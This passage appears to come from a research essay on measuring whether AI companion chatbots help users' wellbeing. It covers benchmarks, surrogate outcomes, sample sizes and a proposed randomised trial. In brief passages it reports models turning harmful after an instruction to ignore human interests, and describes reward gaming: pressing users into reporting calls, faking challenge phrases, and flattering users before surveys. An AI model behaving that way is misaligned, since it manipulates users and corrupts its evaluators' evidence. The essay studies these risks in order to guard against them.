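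HumaneBench tests how well models protect users' wellbeing under pressure. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most chatbots behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into harmful replies. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that 10 of the 15 models began to behave harmfully after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. This matters because a company that builds a companion on someone else's model can give it such instructions. But each test is a single exchange, and *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, by the benchmark's developer, says that finding out whether a model fosters dependence requires methods that track patterns over time.

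Newer benchmarks use longer conversations with simulated users. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play four characters who gradually treat a chatbot as more human, grow attached to it or come to depend on it. It ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models, and two AI judges scored how far each reply went along with this behaviour. The judges ranked the models almost identically but often disagreed about whether a model had given in. In 24 planned comparisons, one judge found a significant increase in 22 and the other in 12.

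The disagreement came largely from how the judges used the scale. One gave the lowest score, for maintaining boundaries, to 52.4% of replies, and the other gave it to 8.9%. Singh and colleagues therefore trust the ranking more than the size of the differences, and they say human ratings are still needed. They also instruct their simulated users to keep escalating and never have a change of heart. This makes the test demanding, but it also means that no reply could help the user.

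In *CompanionBench* (2026), Liu, Chai and colleagues made the simulated user more responsive. Trained on real conversations, it confides more when the companion earns its trust and withdraws when the companion lectures or rushes it. AI judges scored 28 models on ten abilities, including tolerating uncertainty and challenging the user at the right moment. The most common failure was offering warmth instead of real support. Repeating the judging produced nearly the same ranking. However, the benchmark has no human baseline, and the team deferred testing whether scores predict outcomes in real use.

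ImpactBench is the largest of these benchmarks. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 measures of behaviour, each tested in six scenarios on ten models, a total of 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, models often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but they invited the user to keep talking in all but 1.7% of tests. The majority verdict of outside experts matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases, although on some measures the experts agreed with each other only slightly better than chance.

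Mental health specialists have built tests too. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, in which trained psychologists hold long conversations with a chatbot, based on scenarios that clinicians wrote to include obvious and subtle signs of risk. AI companies pay Mpathic, the company that makes mPACT, for consulting, which is a reason to want independent checks.

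None of these teams has shown that users of a higher-scoring model end up better off. MIT Media Lab calls its measures behavioural proxies and says linking them to real outcomes is an essential next step. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because its relationship-seeking AI behaved in ways that INTIMA counts as reinforcing companionship. That AI made people sadder to stop using it but had no detectable effect on their emotional health. A poor score might therefore predict attachment better than it predicts wellbeing.

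To test this properly, researchers could randomly assign people to models with very different scores and follow them for months. Comparing average scores with average outcomes across ten existing models would provide much weaker evidence, because with so few models even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### When a quick measure can replace a slow one

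Developers release new models too often to wait a year for each result, so they need proxies. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a proxy can replace the real outcome in a trial. If T is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the long-term outcome, the central condition is:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The proxy has to predict the outcome, and once we know someone's result on the proxy, learning which treatment they received shouldn't change our prediction. Suppose a developer compares two companions, using mood after one month as a proxy for loneliness after a year, measured on the 20-to-80 scale.

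| | Fills evenings | Helps users meet people |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a good mood after a month | 70% | 50% |
| Their average loneliness after a year | 48 | 38 |
| Average loneliness of the other users after a year | 50 | 50 |
| Average loneliness of all users after a year | 48.6 | 44.0 |

Users of the companion that fills their evenings are in better moods but end up lonelier. Mood fails as a criterion for comparing the companions because users in a good mood have a loneliness score of 48 with that companion and 38 with the other. Within each group, users in a good mood are still less lonely than the rest, so a developer who checked only whether mood predicts loneliness would have found that it does.

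Doctors learned this from treating heart attack patients. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. When a large American trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, more of the people taking the drugs died.

A single proxy rarely captures every way in which a treatment works. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*. For a companion, it would work like this:

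1. Follow a large group of people for a year, and use their mood, sleep, contact with friends and other measures at one month to predict their loneliness at the end.
2. Run a one-month trial of two companions, and use the same formula to predict each participant's loneliness after a year.
3. Take the difference between the two groups' average predictions as the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. Employment over the first year and a half gave a good estimate of the programme's effect over nine years.

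The method assumes that the short-term measures together capture every route by which the companion affects loneliness, and that they predict loneliness equally well in both groups of people. The second assumption is doubtful for companion AI if the year-long data come from people who don't use one. An evening with friends may be less likely to lead to others when someone agreed to it because a companion kept suggesting it than when they arranged it themselves.

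### What happens when a model trains on the proxy

A proxy can pass all these tests and still fail once a developer trains a model to improve it. Suppose users who report calling a friend are usually less lonely a year later. If the developer rewards the companion for such reports, it may learn to encourage two-minute calls just so users can report them, or to press users until they say they called. Reports would then increase, but they would no longer predict lower loneliness as they did when the developer tested them.

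Benchmarks have the same weakness. CompanionBench suggests using some of its scores as a reward in training, to discourage sycophancy. This might work, but a model could also learn phrases that score well for challenging the user without actually challenging them well. The model's score after training would then be poor evidence of progress.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for wellbeing, recommends a safer order in which developers ask willing users follow-up questions days or weeks later, use the answers only for evaluation at first, and train on them only where they have been validated. As a further precaution, the developer could keep some outcomes, such as contact with friends, entirely out of training. It could also repeat the long-term check after each major change to the model, because a proxy that worked for the old model may fail for the new one.

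### Later ratings, breaks and realistic alternatives

A *delayed rating* gives the consequences of a reply time to appear. A month after a conversation, researchers could show a user what they asked for and what the companion replied, and ask whether they are glad it answered that way. This is better than asking whether they like the companion, because someone can like it in general but regret one piece of advice.

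Delayed ratings also have problems. A user may judge good advice about a friend harshly because the friend was in a bad mood, or excuse bad advice because things worked out. Users who quit in anger may never answer, which leaves mostly contented people in the results. Researchers should therefore contact people who stopped using the companion and report how many they couldn't reach.

In a *randomised break*, researchers choose at random when each person goes without the companion. The breaks from Facebook and ChatGPT described earlier were randomised. Random timing avoids the problem that people tend to take a break when something else in their lives is changing, such as when they start a new relationship. The break also shows users what life is like without the companion, so they can compare the two when they decide whether to go back.

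Someone who feels terrible on the second day without a companion AI may be missing something good for them, or going through a withdrawal that will pass. Measuring again after two or four weeks helps distinguish these, though a person with nobody else might stay miserable from loneliness, whether or not the companion was good for them. Researchers shouldn't remove a source of comfort from people at risk of suicide without providing another.

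The trial should also compare the companion with something the person would plausibly do instead. Beforehand, researchers can ask participants how they would spend the time without a companion, then check their answers against a diary. One participant might call a sister, while another might watch television. A companion can be a good replacement for television but a poor one for the call, so a trial that compares it only with sitting in silence will overstate its benefit for most people.

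### How many people a trial needs

Most effects in this field are small, and small effects require large trials. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d if it exists.

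| Effect to detect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

To detect an effect of 0.2, about 400 people per group must finish the trial, so if a fifth drop out, each group needs 500 recruits. Measuring the outcome before the trial as well can reduce that number. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the sample needed.

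Harm to a minority of users is very hard to detect in an average across all users. Suppose a companion harms 10% of its users by 0.5 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average harm is then 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 6,400 people per group. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 10% in advance and recruit only them, about 64 per group would be enough.

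### A trial of requests against inferred needs

A trial could compare a companion that follows requests with one that acts on inferred needs. It should concentrate on one need, such as company, because sleep or confidence would require different outcomes. Participants would be adults who want an AI companion but don't yet have one. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups:

- *Requests*: the companion talks for as long as the user likes, and gives agreement or advice as asked.
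- *Inferred needs*: the companion does the same until it detects signs that the user lacks company. From then on, it asks about the user's life, offers help with contacting people and suggests stopping only when the evidence is strong.
- *No companion*: participants spend the time as they otherwise would, and get access to a companion after the trial.

Both companions would use the same underlying model, with the same warmth, memory and response to a crisis. Otherwise a difference in results might come from one being friendlier. Participants would know before joining that a companion might act on its own view of what they need, since steering people without their knowledge would be wrong even in a trial.

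The same detector should run in both companion groups, but only the second group's companion would act on its flags. Researchers could then compare the flagged users in the two groups. These users should be alike on average, because the two companions behave identically until the first flag. Comparing all users instead would dilute the effect, because it would include those the detector never flagged.

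Before anyone starts, an interviewer who never sees the detector's results would assess whether each participant lacks company. The participant would also keep a diary for two weeks and write down what they hope will change. Comparing the interviewer's assessments with the detector's flags tests the first claim. If flagged users lack company no more often than unflagged ones, the companion isn't detecting the need, even if its suggestions are popular.

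The main outcome would be loneliness after six months, measured with questions that refer only to people. Secondary outcomes would include time with people the participant wants to see, life satisfaction, sleep, dependence on the companion and progress towards the participant's own goals. Progress towards goals matters for someone like the man writing a book, who might become less lonely but make less progress on what he cares about most. A final survey after twelve months would show whether any benefit lasts.

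To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between flagged users in the two companion groups, the trial needs about 400 of them in each group at the end. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of their participants in four weeks, so losing a third in six months is plausible. If the detector flags 40% of users in the first month, each group should start with 1,500 people so that 1,000 finish, 400 of them flagged. The three groups would need 4,500 people in total. Comparing either whole companion group with the group without a companion could then detect an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations.

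Researchers should name a few subgroups in advance, especially people who live alone or are housebound, people with little support, and people whose families treat them badly. If isolated people made up a fifth of the flagged users, there would be only 80 in each group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.45. Recruiting until they made up half would lower the detectable effect to about 0.28. Showing that a companion works better for one half of the users than for the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

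Researchers should analyze all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who stop using the companion. Some users may find a companion that acts on inferred needs irritating and move to another app, and their leaving is part of the effect being tested. For the same reason, researchers should record participants' use of other chatbots and should not pay them for using the assigned one.

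An independent safety board would review the results during the trial and could stop it. Checking the main outcome five times at the usual 5% threshold would raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%, so the board should require much stronger evidence to declare an early success. It should act on weaker evidence than that when the results suggest harm, such as more suicidal crises in one group. Participants could leave at any time, and anyone in crisis would be put in touch with a person. Even a trial this large could miss rare disasters. If none occurred among 1,500 users, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500.

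### Keeping the companion out of the verdict

The hardest part is the third claim, because either companion may have changed the standard by which users judge it. Researchers can't remove this influence completely, but they can limit and measure it:

- Ask participants before the trial how they would want a companion to act in several situations, and by what standard they will judge it. At the end, ask them to judge it by that standard and by their current one.
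- Send all questionnaires from outside the app. The companion should have no access to the questions or answers, and developers should not train it on them.
- Search the conversations for attempts to influence the ratings, such as telling a user how much progress they have made just before a survey.
- Ask for the final verdict after a two-week break from the companion, with other support available, and again some months later.
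- With the participant's permission, ask a friend or relative how often they have been in touch. Their account is a check on the facts, and doesn't replace the participant's judgement of whether the contact was welcome.

Participants also need to know what happened before they can give an informed verdict. An interviewer could show the man what he asked for on the evening when the companion inferred that he was avoiding people, along with its reasons for the inference. If he says he was just tired, that counts against the inference, while if he says the companion was right but should have kept quiet, that counts against acting on it.

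The second companion might reduce loneliness even though most flagged users, fully informed and after a break, still say they would rather have had what they asked for. That would be good evidence for offering the second companion as a setting, but not for making it the default. If users approved of it but were as lonely as everyone else, it would not have met their need.
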